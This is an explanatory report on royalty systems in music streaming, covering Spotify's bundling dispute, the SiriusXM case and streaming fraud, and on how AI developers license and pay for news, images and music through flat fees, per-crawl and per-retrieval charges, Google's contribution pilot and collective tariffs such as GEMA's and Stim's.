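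On 1 September 2026 Torres refused to let the MLC appeal the bundle ruling before the rest of the case ends, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026). She also struck out Spotify's defence that the MLC had singled it out while ignoring similar reporting by other services. Premium therefore remains a bundle for now, and the court has not yet decided whether Spotify calculated the royalties correctly.

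Spotify has told investors that if the MLC won completely, it would owe about €410 million ($473 million) for March 2024 to March 2026, plus possible penalties and interest. A trade-press column in December 2026 put the amount Spotify had kept at $592 million over roughly two and a half years. Both figures come to around $19 million a month, so the column may have relied on Spotify's own estimate. The publishers' projection of more than $3.1 billion in losses by 2032 is much less certain because it assumes the rules stay the same.

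Some publishers have responded to the royalty cut by licensing their songs to Spotify directly. Universal's publishing arm and Warner Chappell signed US deals in early 2025, and Kobalt and Sony followed. The deals would offset part of Spotify's liability, but the NMPA maintains that they mostly pay for new rights, such as music videos and lyrics, and don't reverse the cut. They also help only publishers large enough to get a direct deal.

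The publishers have also asked the Board for a new formula for 2028 to 2032, which would charge services the greatest of 20% of revenue, 40% of what they pay labels, $2.40 per subscriber a month, or $0.004 per play. On a $10.99 plan, the subscriber minimum would exceed the revenue share, and the charge per play would exceed both for anyone who played more than 600 songs a month. Bundling would save a service much less, because calling Premium a bundle doesn't change the number of subscribers or plays. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 rates, and Amazon wants to cut the headline percentage to 13.4%. The Board has not yet decided.

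A revenue share for AI would have the same problem. A developer that included music generation in a general chatbot subscription would have to decide how much of the price came from music, and it might not sell music generation separately. An AI contract based on revenue therefore needs a rule for dividing the price of a package, preferably one that doesn't use the developer's own list prices.

### SiriusXM and the right to sue

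SiriusXM, the US satellite radio company, also sells combined packages, and its dispute shows what can go wrong after an audit. SoundExchange collects royalties for labels and performers from digital radio services under another compulsory licence. Satellite radio pays a percentage of revenue, currently 15.5%, while online radio pays a fixed sum per play. A company therefore owes no percentage on revenue it assigns to online listening, and its payment per play stays the same. On a $20 combined package, SiriusXM would owe $3.10 in satellite royalties if it assigned all the revenue to satellite, and $2.17 if it assigned $6 to online listening.

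SoundExchange sued SiriusXM in 2023, accusing it of using its packages to shrink the satellite revenue on which it owed royalties. SoundExchange cited an audit by the accounting firm Adeptus Partners that allegedly confirmed an underpayment, according to Radio Ink's *Judge Strips SoundExchange of Legal Power to Enforce Royalties*. According to the law journal article *SoundExchange v. Sirius XM*, SoundExchange argued that SiriusXM should have paid royalties on a share of each package's price proportional to how much customers used satellite radio.

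No court has decided whether the allocation was wrong. In August 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed the case, ruling that the Copyright Act does not give SoundExchange a right to sue. Congress had expressly given the MLC that right for mechanical royalties but had not done the same for SoundExchange. SoundExchange appealed to the Second Circuit that September (SoundExchange, 2025).

An audit is therefore of limited use if the collector cannot enforce the result. Wood (2026) argues in *Chopped and Screwed* that the ruling undermines the bargain behind the compulsory licence, under which rightsholders gave up the power to refuse and expected payment in return. SoundExchange had some success with an earlier suit, filed in 2013, over deductions from revenue, which SiriusXM paid $150 million to settle in 2018. The settlement did not prevent the second dispute, since a company can follow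 agreed rules on deductions and still divide a package in a way the collector disputes.

### Steering listeners toward cheaper music

If a service owes the same share of revenue whatever people play, it has no financial reason to prefer one song to another. It gains from steering listeners only when some music costs less. The compulsory licence sets the same terms for every composition, but services negotiate the price of recordings, so that price can differ.

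In 2020 Spotify announced Discovery Mode, which lets a label or artist choose tracks for Spotify to favour in settings such as radio and autoplay. In return, Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from the resulting streams in those settings. The first musicians to join may gain enough listeners to make up for the lost royalties. If all musicians join, their tracks compete as before and they all earn 30% less on those streams. In 2021 two senior members of the House Judiciary Committee warned Spotify that the programme could set off a race to the bottom. Their letter was not binding, and Spotify kept the programme.

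Commissioned background music saves money in a similar way. The journalist Liz Pelly reported in *Harper's Magazine* in late 2024 that Spotify had filled many playlists for studying, relaxing or sleeping with tracks that production companies supplied on cheaper terms, often under invented artist names. Spotify has denied creating fake artists. Such playlists lend themselves to substitution because listeners choose a mood and seldom notice who is playing.

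A single royalty rate for every recording would remove a service's gain from steering listeners from one licensed recording to another. It would not stop the service from promoting music it owns, or podcasts that need no music licence.

### Royalties with no known owner

Every stream identifies a recording, but the mechanical royalty is owed to whoever owns the composition, and the data supplied with a recording often did not name the owner. Streaming services therefore used many songs without paying their writers. Some held the money in reserve, and some were sued. Spotify agreed in 2017 to pay about $43 million to settle one class action.

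The Music Modernization Act of 2018 protected music services from certain past claims if they handed over the royalties they could not match to an owner. Twenty services transferred about $424 million to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) in February 2021, including $163 million from Apple and $152 million from Spotify. The MLC also maintains a public database of who owns each composition, where songwriters and publishers can register works and claim money.

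Before the Act, a service had little reason to search for missing owners because it did not have to pay the ones it did not find. The database has largely fixed this for new royalties, and the MLC has reported matching about 90% of the money it handles. Older royalties are harder to match because the original records were poor.

But the remedy created a new conflict of interest. The law allows the MLC to distribute unclaimed royalties to known publishers by market share. Large publishers therefore gain when a small songwriter's money goes unclaimed, and publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the MLC's board. The designers of an AI royalty pool would need to decide in advance what happens to unclaimed money, and preferably not give it to the people responsible for finding its owners.

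### Fake plays and the 1,000-stream threshold

A pro rata pool pays for plays regardless of what the listener paid, so one account can generate far more in royalties than its subscription costs. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, built a business on this. According to his 2024 indictment, he calculated in 2017 that 1,040 automated accounts could each play 636 songs a day. At half a cent a play, that would bring in about $1.2 million a year, or roughly $95 a month per account, while a subscription cost about $10 a month.

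Smith eventually ran up to 10,000 accounts and spread their plays over hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs so no single song would look suspiciously popular. In one month of 2023 his accounts produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). He collected about $8 million between 2017 and 2024.

A distributor, a company that delivers musicians' tracks to streaming services, flagged Michael Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith denied it and kept collecting royalties for another six years. He pleaded guilty in March 2026, and on 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) reports.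 Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. His conviction is the first in the US for streaming fraud, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026), and he has agreed to return the $8 million.

Fake plays mostly cost other rightsholders, not the streaming service. When the royalty pool is a fixed share of revenue, the service pays out roughly the same total whether plays are real or fake, and it also collects subscription fees from the bot accounts. Doing little about fraud still risks its reputation and its relations with labels. The rapper RBX tried to hold Spotify responsible in a proposed class action, but a federal judge in California permanently dismissed it, finding that the company had no duty to protect artists from misconduct by third parties, according to Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit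 For Good*.

In 2024, Spotify began paying recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. The money that tracks below that threshold would have earned goes to the tracks that qualify. Spotify argued that the excluded tracks earned an average of three cents a month each, which often never reached the musician because distributors set a minimum for withdrawals. It also said the threshold would make it harder to profit from uploading huge numbers of tracks that each get a few plays.

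The threshold achieves its first aim, since Spotify no longer pays out millions of tiny sums. But the musicians who lose those sums are mostly honest, and the rule would not have stopped a fraud as large as Smith's. At the rate of his best-known month, he would have had about 970 million streams in a year. If a quarter of them had been on Spotify, they could have lifted about 240,000 tracks past the threshold. Mass uploading also continued. In September 2025, more than a year after the rule took effect, Spotify announced it had removed over 75 million spam tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *From the MLC’s ‘bundling’ lawsuit revival to Spotify deleting 75m+ ‘spammy’ tracks*.

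Spotify now also charges labels and distributors for tracks with flagrantly artificial streams, which gives the companies that deliver the music a reason to check it. In September 2026, Sony, Universal and other music companies formed a group to fight streaming fraud, according to Law360's *Sony, Universal Join Push Against Music Streaming Fraud*. It is too early to tell how much either measure helps.

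Dividing the money differently would reduce the incentive more directly. In 2021 SoundCloud, a smaller service, began dividing some subscribers' payments only among the musicians each one played. This way, a bot account with a $10 subscription cannot earn its owner more than $10. Spotify and Apple, however, still pool the money.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A streaming service knows which recording it played, so its main difficulty in paying royalties is finding the owners, and a better database can solve most of that. A music generator has no record of which songs contributed to a synth ballad it produces, and no database could supply one.

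The law firm Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) points out that music payments already rely on samples, proxies and reporting thresholds, and argues that attribution for AI need only be fit for its purpose, not certain. This is a fair reply to demands for perfect accuracy. But when a performance society samples radio broadcasts, it is estimating an actual count of plays, and it can check the estimate by logging every song for a week. Nobody has an equivalent count for an AI output, and two reasonable methods may give different answers with no simple way to decide between them. The analogy with radio is therefore much stronger for collecting the money than for dividing it. For retrieved articles, which a developer can count much as a music service counts streams, the analogy holds for both.

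Fraud would also take a different form. If an AI pool paid for each work in the training data, a cheat would try to add works, as Smith did with his AI-generated songs, but would not need fake listeners. If the pool paid according to estimated influence, a cheat might generate many outputs resembling his own catalogue. That would be unprofitable if he paid more for the outputs than he got back, but free outputs could make it worthwhile.

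Developers can also replace individual works much more easily than streaming services can. Subscribers notice when a hit song disappears, so a service has to accept the label's terms or lose customers. It therefore saves money mainly on music that people play in the background. A developer can leave one expensive document out of billions before training begins, and hardly any of its customers would notice.

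The difference is smaller for large catalogues. A music generator trained without any recordings from the three largest labels might well sound worse, so its developer would have a reason to pay them. But even a large label is in a weaker position after training than it would be with a streaming service. When a licence ends, a streaming service has to take the songs down, but an AI developer still has a model trained on them and can keep selling its outputs unless the contract or a court prevents it.

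## What current AI deals measure and pay for

Since 2023, AI developers have signed deals directly with many publishers, websites and image libraries. Under some deals, the developer pays a flat annual sum and counts nothing. Under others, it counts the pages its software collects, the documents its chatbot fetches, or how much each document contributed to an answer. A few companies share revenue.

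### Flat annual fees

OpenAI pays several news publishers amounts that don't depend on how often ChatGPT draws on their articles. Its agreement with News Corp, at about $50 million a year, is the largest on a list compiled by Quartz. The list also shows that Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, gets about $13 million a year for three years, and the Financial Times gets between $5 million and $10 million a year.

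Some OpenAI contracts may include variable payments as well. In 2024 the trade magazine Adweek obtained a pitch in which OpenAI offered publishers a guaranteed sum for access to their archives, plus a variable sum based on how many users engaged with their articles in ChatGPT. The offer separated payment for the archive, which OpenAI could train on, from payment for displaying articles, which it could count.

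Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Quartz list. The licence lets Amazon train its models on the newspaper's articles and show summaries of them through its assistant Alexa, so one flat fee covers both uses. Amazon has negotiated payment by use with other publishers, but the rates are not public.

Meta entered the market later and has mostly chosen flat fees. It signed seven multi-year deals in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today, and a three-year deal with News Corp worth up to $50 million a year became public in March 2026. Meta has also signed a deal with Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). An executive at the magazine group People Inc. described its Meta contract as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Meta's personal assistant,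 Muse, passed 10 million downloads in its first 40 days. If the contract is as flat as the executive suggests, People Inc. earns nothing extra from that growth until the contract comes up for renewal.

The public usually learns an AI deal's total value and length, often from a leak, but rarely its other terms. People Inc. told investors that Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to $52.7 million of quarterly revenue from "licensing and other", without giving either company's share. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that publishers themselves negotiate without knowing how often a developer uses their work or how much it earns from that use. Many publishers had also hoped that a deal would bring them readers. Those with deals at first received many more clicks from AI products than those without, but by the end of 2025 that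 advantage had almost disappeared.

Reddit's deals show why a supplier may regret a flat fee. In early 2024 it agreed to let Google train its Gemini models on users' posts for about $60 million a year. In July 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors that "every variable has changed since we signed those first deals". Reddit has since discussed dynamic pricing with Google and OpenAI, under which they would pay it more as its posts became more valuable to AI answers. Its first contracts ran for only two or three years, so it could soon ask for a higher price. A short fixed term therefore ties payment to use, though slowly and roughly, provided the developer still needs the material when the term ends.

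### Payment per crawl

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025 and opened a marketplace in which sites can charge them for access. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with a price and sends the page only if the crawler's operator accepts the charge.

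The system needs no negotiation, and a small site can use it as easily as a newspaper can. But the fee is for a copy, which the developer can reuse. If a developer pays one cent to crawl an article, stores it, and uses it in 50,000 chatbot answers, the publisher still earns one cent. Unless the terms forbid it, the developer could also train on the article without paying more. A fee per crawl therefore works like a very small fixed fee that grows only if the developer crawls the article again.

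One price for every page also suits few publishers. Toshit Panigrahi runs TollBit, which sells crawler access on publishers' behalf. He says in Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* that a flat fee for crawling "does not work at all". TollBit lets publishers vary the price by a page's age, section or keywords. A publishing executive told Digiday that AI agents rush to copy one of the company's annual features in the first 24 hours, when the company could charge a good price, and that a day later it probably couldn't. The executive would also want to know whether the buyer planned to use the feature once, index it forever or train a model on it, but a publisher can't tell that from a page request.

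Charging crawlers also depends on keeping out the ones that don't pay. Digiday notes that publishers' attempts to block them have not been very effective. Every crawler that gets in free lowers the price publishers can charge.

### Payment per retrieval and shares of revenue

Charging each time a chatbot uses an article solves the problem of the stored copy. Microsoft's marketplace for publishers works this way, with its Copilot assistant as the first buyer. People Inc. joined it in 2025, so it now sells its articles to Meta at a flat rate and to Microsoft by use. Comparing the two deals would be an unusually good test of which arrangement earns more, but only People Inc. has the figures.

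Microsoft has struggled to set prices. Its publishing partners spent about six months working out how to charge more for an investigation, for example, than for a list of football scores. Nikhil Kolar, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, told Digiday that a separate price for every article and every use would make costs unpredictable for buyers, so the company needs something simpler. But a simpler system brings back the flat price that TollBit rejected.

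Jonathan Woahn, a co-founder of Cashmere, which helps publishers sell content to AI services, says the AI search engine Perplexity pays publishers whenever their licensed content helps produce an answer. In 2025 Perplexity also launched Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription, and promised publishers 80% of the revenue, or $4 per subscriber each month. Its more expensive plans also include Comet Plus, so it must decide how much of their price to count as Comet Plus revenue. Spotify's audiobook bundle raised the same problem for songwriters.

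ProRata, a start-up with a search product called Gist.AI, shows advertisements beside its answers and gives half of the revenue to the publishers whose material contributed. If an answer earns two cents, the publishers share one cent. If ProRata estimates that one article supplied 60% of the answer and another 40%, their publishers receive 0.6 and 0.4 cents.

These percentages are far more generous than anything a large developer has offered, but they apply to little revenue. ProRata would need $100 million in annual revenue from answers based on News Corp's articles alone to match the $50 million a year that OpenAI pays News Corp. A start-up can promise half its revenue partly because it has little revenue to share at first.

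### Google's AI contribution pilot

According to Fortune (2024), Google told reporters in October 2024 that it would not share advertising revenue with publishers cited in AI Overviews, the summaries it puts above some search results. It has also avoided large news deals like those OpenAI signed. By 2026, however, it was paying some websites through its AI contribution pilot. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) gave the first detailed account of the pilot on 14 September.

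Google runs the pilot through Search Console, its free tool for tracking how a site performs in search. Invited publishers accept the terms there without negotiating a contract, and they can leave at any time. They earn money when their pages contribute "significantly" to responses in AI Overviews, AI Mode (Google's conversational search), or the Gemini app. They see a monthly total with some history, but no breakdown by page or answer.

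Google's pilot pays publishers only for material that can influence an AI response while the system is generating it, according to the Google help document quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI*. Google may afterward consult a page to confirm a fact or add a link to it, but it pays for neither, so a publisher can be listed as a source under an answer and receive no money. The pilot doesn't pay for training either. Markham Erickson, in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, ties it to grounding, or retrieval.

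About 100 publishers were taking part by the end of September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, relays that one early participant makes more than $1 million a year, another made $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months, and smaller sites earned less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments were less than a thousandth of their advertising revenue.

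At that rate, a site with $2 million in advertising revenue would receive less than $2,000 a year. AI answers may cost it much more in lost visits. A trade association study cited in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) found that Google referrals to eight large British publishing groups fell by 7.1% in one quarter. If half of a site's advertising revenue came from visitors sent by Google, a fall of that size would cost it about 3.5% of the total, or 35 times the payment. AI answers may not have caused all of the fall, but the loss would exceed the payment even if they caused only a small part of it. Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026) reports that two publishing executives called the sums "peanuts" and "lowball numbers".

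Google hasn't published how it calculates the payments. Search Console reports introduced in June 2026 show how often a site appears in AI search features, but a publisher can't get a meaningful rate by dividing its earnings by its appearances. An appearance may be one of the links that earn nothing, and Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes reports for Search and Discover, not for the Gemini app. Payments also change from month to month without explanation, so participants can't plan around them.

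The lack of a method matters more in Google's pilot than in the Spotify dispute. Publishers could sue Spotify over its arithmetic because the law set a formula and they knew Spotify's prices. Google chooses the sources, judges what each contributed, sets the price and reports the total. It could reduce its bill by drawing more on the millions of sites outside the pilot, and participants could not tell. There is no evidence that Google does this. But anime and gaming, where fewer sites compete, tend to earn more than widely covered topics, which suggests that the availability of substitutes affects payments.

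Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione call the pilot a "legal fig leaf", meaning that small payments help Google look fair while it fights larger claims. Penske Media, the publisher of Rolling Stone, has sued Google over AI Overviews, and the European Commission is investigating the company's use of publishers' content. Google describes the scheme as an early pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content. Both accounts may be true, since a company under investigation also has good reason to find out what payment would be workable.

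A publisher that finds the price too low has few ways to raise it. Leaving the pilot stops the payments, but Google can still use the site's pages in its answers, as it does with the pages of sites it never invited. The owner can opt out of the AI search features without lowering the site's ranking in ordinary results, but Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* explains that the site then gets no visits from those features. Few publishers are likely to accept that while their search traffic is already falling.

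One advantage of the pilot over the large news deals is that a hobby site with no lawyer can join and start earning, if Google invites it. If Google published its method and opened the scheme to everyone, the scheme would reach many more rightsholders than bilateral contracts could.

### Why developers meter retrieval and not training

In the deals described so far, developers rarely tie payments for training to use, and they often pay a flat rate for retrieval too.

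| Arrangement | What raises the payment | Uses it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's news deals | Mostly nothing until renewal | Training and display |
| Amazon and the New York Times | Nothing until renewal | Training and display |
| Google and Reddit, 2024 | Nothing until renewal | Training |
| Pay-per-crawl | Each new copy | Whatever the terms allow |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Each use in an answer | Mainly retrieval |
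| Google's pilot | Contribution as Google judges it | Retrieval |
| Perplexity and ProRata | Use and revenue | Retrieval |
| Shutterstock's Contributor Fund | New dataset sales and sales of generated images | Training |

The simplest explanation is that each retrieval can be logged, while training leaves no comparable record of how much each work was used. Control over access probably matters as much. A chatbot needs new articles every day, so a publisher that withdraws can cut off its supply, but the publisher loses that leverage over training once the training is finished.

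Developers also have a legal reason to keep the two kinds of payment apart. Google's *Partnerships to improve our AI products* says that the company trains mainly on public web pages and considers this fair use. Google pays for closed or offline datasets, richer metadata and real-time factual information, which its crawlers can't simply collect. A royalty on training would be hard to reconcile with the argument that training on public pages needs no licence.

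The clearest exception is in images. Shutterstock created its Contributor Fund in 2022, when it began to offer an image generator built with OpenAI. The fund pays photographers out of the fees that developers pay for datasets from Shutterstock's library, which it divides according to how much of each photographer's material the datasets contain. It also pays them out of the revenue from images that customers generate with Shutterstock's own tool.

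Only the second source rises with use of the AI. A developer that buys a dataset pays Shutterstock an agreed sum, and the photographer earns more only if Shutterstock sells another dataset. Quartz reports that Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023 and expected $138 million in 2024. That is very little per image, because the library holds hundreds of millions of them. If Shutterstock passed on 20% of the 2024 figure and divided it over 500 million images, photographers would earn about five and a half cents per image.

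Getty Images, its main rival, took a similar approach when it launched a generator in 2023. It promised photographers a yearly share of the tool's revenue, with part split equally among files and part based on what each photographer's pictures earned in ordinary sales. Neither company tries to trace an output to the pictures that influenced it. A rough rule is enough because each company knows all its contributors and their files, and the contributors have accepted its terms.

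ElevenLabs, which makes speech software, lets people add a copy of their own voice to its library and pays them according to how much text other customers have that voice read. Customers pick the voice by name, so the company can calculate payment from a log of its use. That log doesn't record the contribution of voice actors whose recordings helped train the general model but whose voices no customer selects.

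Music has moved furthest toward paying by use for training. The publisher Kobalt announced in 2025 that its licence to ElevenLabs for a music generator included a share of revenue, and Suno's agreement with Warner Music also includes one. The companies made these deals without a log of use, probably because the music companies were already suing developers and own large catalogues that are harder to replace than a newspaper's archive. These exceptions suggest that a log makes payment by use cheap to administer, but bargaining power determines whether it extends to training.

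### Whether training licences will last

Woahn extends the retrieval pattern, arguing that publishers should stop expecting a lasting income from training. He compares a model to an engineering student who pays for textbooks once, after which the university collects nothing when she uses what she learned. Clients pay the graduate to work on their problems, just as users pay for answers. Developers therefore earn revenue repeatedly at inference, while training is an occasional cost they want to keep down.

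Woahn expects that cost to shrink for four reasons. A developer can reuse a good dataset for several generations of models. Chinese developers release strong models trained on unlicensed material, which limits what others will pay. American judges in 2025 leaned toward treating training as fair use. Developers have already used most good public text, so they now want small, specialised collections more than bulk archives.

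Woahn's legal reason is weaker than when he wrote, because the Third Circuit has since rejected a fair use defence in the ROSS case and the Munich court has found training without a licence unlawful. Reuse of datasets also depends on the contract, which can forbid it or set a fee for each training run, though a publisher needs some bargaining power to get such terms. The point about specialised data seems right, and it fits what Google says it buys. Press Gazette quotes a Google policy paper that calls deals for "specialised, non-public" content the most likely to prove sustainable. Woahn's company stands to gain if publishers turn to selling content at inference, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

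Rightsholders' groups reply that the market is already large and growing. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists agreements to illustrate what it calls "robust and expanding" licensing markets. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (2026), the Alliance's chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, treats licences as part of what makes AI progress possible. These groups have a legal interest too, because a visible trade in training licences helps rightsholders counter a fair use defence by arguing that unlicensed training costs them sales.

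Estimates of the market's size are too inconsistent to support either side. Quartz cites one firm that valued the whole market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025, and another that valued dataset licensing, supposedly only part of it, at $4.8 billion. The deals are more informative. The academic publisher Wiley sold access to its content for $23 million and then again for $21 million. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million in AI revenue in one year. So publishers of specialised material can find more than one buyer. But two sales are not a yearly income, and most newer news deals pay for access to current articles rather than a finished archive.

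Renewals would be better evidence in this argument than deal totals. Axel Springer signed its three-year deal with OpenAI in December 2023, so it is due to expire about now. Renewing at a similar price mainly for fresh articles would support Woahn, while paying again for the old archive would support the rightsholders.

### Answering from the weights

A developer that pays for each retrieval, and pays nothing when the model answers from its weights, saves money by retrieving less. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a month and could consult two licensed articles for each, at half a cent an article. Consulting them every time would cost $1 million a month. If it consulted them only for the fifth of questions that concern recent events, the bill would fall to $200,000. The publishers' older articles may still have helped the model answer the other 80 million questions, but the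 publishers would earn nothing for those answers.

Like the per-output fee in the music generator example, this fee makes each extra use more expensive. The developer will pay a cent for two articles only if they improve the answer by more than a cent's worth. Under a flat deal like the one People Inc. describes with Meta, another retrieval adds no fee, so the chatbot can consult the articles whenever they help at all. Publishers that want readers to see their names under answers may appear there less often if they charge per retrieval.

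Google's pilot adds a version of this incentive. Because pages that confirm a fact after generation don't qualify, Google would owe nothing for an answer that Gemini drafted from its weights and then checked against a publisher's article, even if the article revealed an error. Google may have chosen this rule simply because a page's influence on the wording is easier to defend than its influence on the checking, but the rule still favours answering first and looking things up later.

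A developer can also deliberately train more knowledge into the weights, for example by training a new model every few months, so that fewer questions need a lookup. It could even train on answers its chatbot wrote using paid articles, unless the contract rules that out. Copyright doesn't protect facts as such, so a developer may also fetch a football score once and store it in its own database.

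A model's weights don't contain this morning's news, users often want to see a source, and answers written without retrieved documents contain more mistakes. Paid retrieval will therefore survive for news, prices and research, where freshness or accuracy is worth the fee. Cookery books, textbooks and old reporting are less likely to keep earning retrieval fees, because a model trained on them can answer most questions about their subjects without fetching them.

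Brookings calls it a "category error" to price retrieval separately while treating the trained model as something publishers have already donated. It argues that the retrieval layer would be useless without a model that learned to write from publishers' work. That is true of publishers' work as a whole, but it doesn't set a price for any single publisher's work, because the model would have learned to write without it. A publisher with enough bargaining power can ask for payment for both training and retrieval, as in OpenAI's 2024 pitch, which included a guaranteed sum for the archive and a variable one for display.

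A percentage of all revenue would remove the developer's gain, because the developer would owe the same amount however the chatbot produced its answer. The developer would still have to decide who gets the money from an answer for which the chatbot fetched nothing.

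## Collective licences and the division of their pools

When a developer owes a percentage of its revenue under a collective licence, the rightsholders decide among themselves how to divide the money. Collective pools for AI have existed only since 2024, and few developers have paid into one.

### From mandate to payment

A voluntary pool starts with a mandate, the contract in which a rightsholder authorises an organisation to license its works and collect the money. Under an exclusive mandate only the organisation can license the works, while a non-exclusive one lets the rightsholder make its own deals as well. *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025) describes the societies that license text and images as mostly handling the copying of works already on the market, where owners cannot practically manage the rights alone or choose not to.

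The organisation then sells every developer the same licence at a published price or formula, called the tariff. The licence might not include copies of the works. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), which licenses text in the United States, offers a licence for training AI systems that people outside the licensee's organisation will use. CCC's *AI Systems Training License* (2026) applies to content the developer has bought or subscribed to, so the developer pays once for access to a journal and again for permission to train on it.

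Next, the developer reports the figure the tariff is based on, such as revenue or the number of outputs, and pays. The organisation deducts its running costs and divides the rest. The MLC deducts nothing from mechanical royalties, because the law makes streaming services cover its costs. No such law applies to a voluntary pool, so its members bear the expense.

Finally, the organisation applies its division rules and pays its members. The News/Media Alliance, a US publishers' association, advises members in its *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) to compare agents' costs, division rules, membership and governance. The Alliance also offers its own opt-in licence with ProRata, so members should include it in that comparison.

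### GEMA's tariff

GEMA published its licensing model for generative AI in September 2024. GEMA's *Two components* describes a payment from the company that runs the generator and another from whoever later uses the music.

The company owes GEMA 30% of the net income from its generative model or system. "Net income" probably means revenue after items such as sales tax, not profit, because GEMA's examples are subscription fees and other revenue from the outputs. When income is low or zero, the company owes a minimum that rises with the amount of output.

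Any provider operating in the German market owes the tariff, even if it trained its model in a country with looser copyright law. GEMA justifies this by citing research suggesting that training data remains embedded in the finished model. The Munich court accepted that claim only for the famous songs in GEMA's two lawsuits, but the tariff does not distinguish memorised songs from others.

GEMA's 30% rate covers only compositions. Developers may need separate licences for recordings, and streaming services pay far more for those. In the earlier example of a $10.99 subscription, the labels received $5.70 and the songwriters $1.68. If the labels asked AI developers for the same multiple of GEMA's rate, the two claims together would exceed the developer's entire revenue. Either GEMA would have to accept less, or the labels would have to accept a much smaller multiple than they get from streaming.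 The Munich rulings dealt with infringement and did not decide whether 30% is a fair price.

GEMA's charge for later use applies when, for example, a shop plays generated songs as background music or someone puts them on a music platform. GEMA wants rightsholders to receive at least as much as they would for human-made music. If a shop paid €60 a month to play ordinary songs, switching to otherwise royalty-free AI songs would save it nothing under this proposal. The rule would also remove a streaming service's gain from filling playlists with such songs.

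This charge would affect developers indirectly, because customers who plan to sell their songs will pay less for a generator if they will owe money on each song later. GEMA would also have to identify generated songs. Someone who passes off a generated song as his own avoids the charge and can also claim a songwriter's royalties.

### Stim's opt-in licence

Stim, the Swedish society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, signed up a developer before GEMA publicly did. Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers make covers and AI-generated songs, was the first company to use Stim's 2025 licence. According to *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of such societies, songwriters earn money both from training and from later consumption of the outputs. Licensees pay a mix of fees and revenue shares, and they must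 use outside attribution software to estimate which songs influenced each output.

Stim deliberately started with two start-ups and a limited repertoire. This limits the effect of any mistakes, but it also means we don't yet know what a large developer would pay, or whether the division rules would work across millions of songs.

In May 2026 Stim's members voted to create a separate category for AI rights, which took effect on 1 June. The category includes all members automatically, but no song is available for licensing until its creator approves it (Stim, 2026). Members can approve particular songs, approve none and leave Stim to monitor the rights, or withdraw their AI rights from Stim and manage them elsewhere.

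The middle choice gives Stim some bargaining power. A songwriter who wants nothing to do with AI still has an organisation watching for unlicensed use, and a developer cannot treat her silence as permission. But approving songs one by one makes the repertoire grow slowly. A writer with 200 songs has to make 200 decisions, and a writer whose songs are in demand may withhold them all and wait for a better offer. The pool could then contain many songs that developers don't particularly want.

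### The Internet Licensing Collective and RSL

Publishers have taken a different route, starting with a technical standard called Really Simple Licensing (RSL). A website's robots.txt file can only permit or refuse crawlers access to its pages. RSL adds terms that software can read. A site can offer its pages for free, in exchange for credit, by subscription, for a payment per crawl, or for a payment each time an AI system uses them to generate a response. RSL Collective's launch announcement of September 2025, *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing*, lists these options.

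RSL Collective told a House of Lords committee in written evidence, *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, that a publisher using the yes-or-no file to opt its articles out of AI summaries can also lose its place in ordinary search results. With RSL, a publisher can permit search and charge for training, and can set different terms for companies and schools or for different countries.

RSL Collective's *The Collective Rights Platform for the AI-first Internet* includes a sample licence a few lines long. It applies to every page of a site, permits all AI uses, and refers to the collective's standard licence for the payment terms. The owner of a small blog could copy it without negotiating a price, but a crawler can still ignore the file. Veseling (2026) reports in *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* that John Boyden of RSL told publishers in April 2026 that Cloudflare and two similar companies, Akamai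 and Fastly, had signed up to use the standard to check crawlers.

The standard's founders also set up a nonprofit, the RSL Collective, to negotiate for publishers. Doug Leeds, a former head of the search engine Ask.com, runs it with Eckart Walther, a co-creator of the web syndication format RSS. On 12 November 2026 the collective relaunched as the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms and its first commercial licensee, Yahoo's AI search engine Scout.

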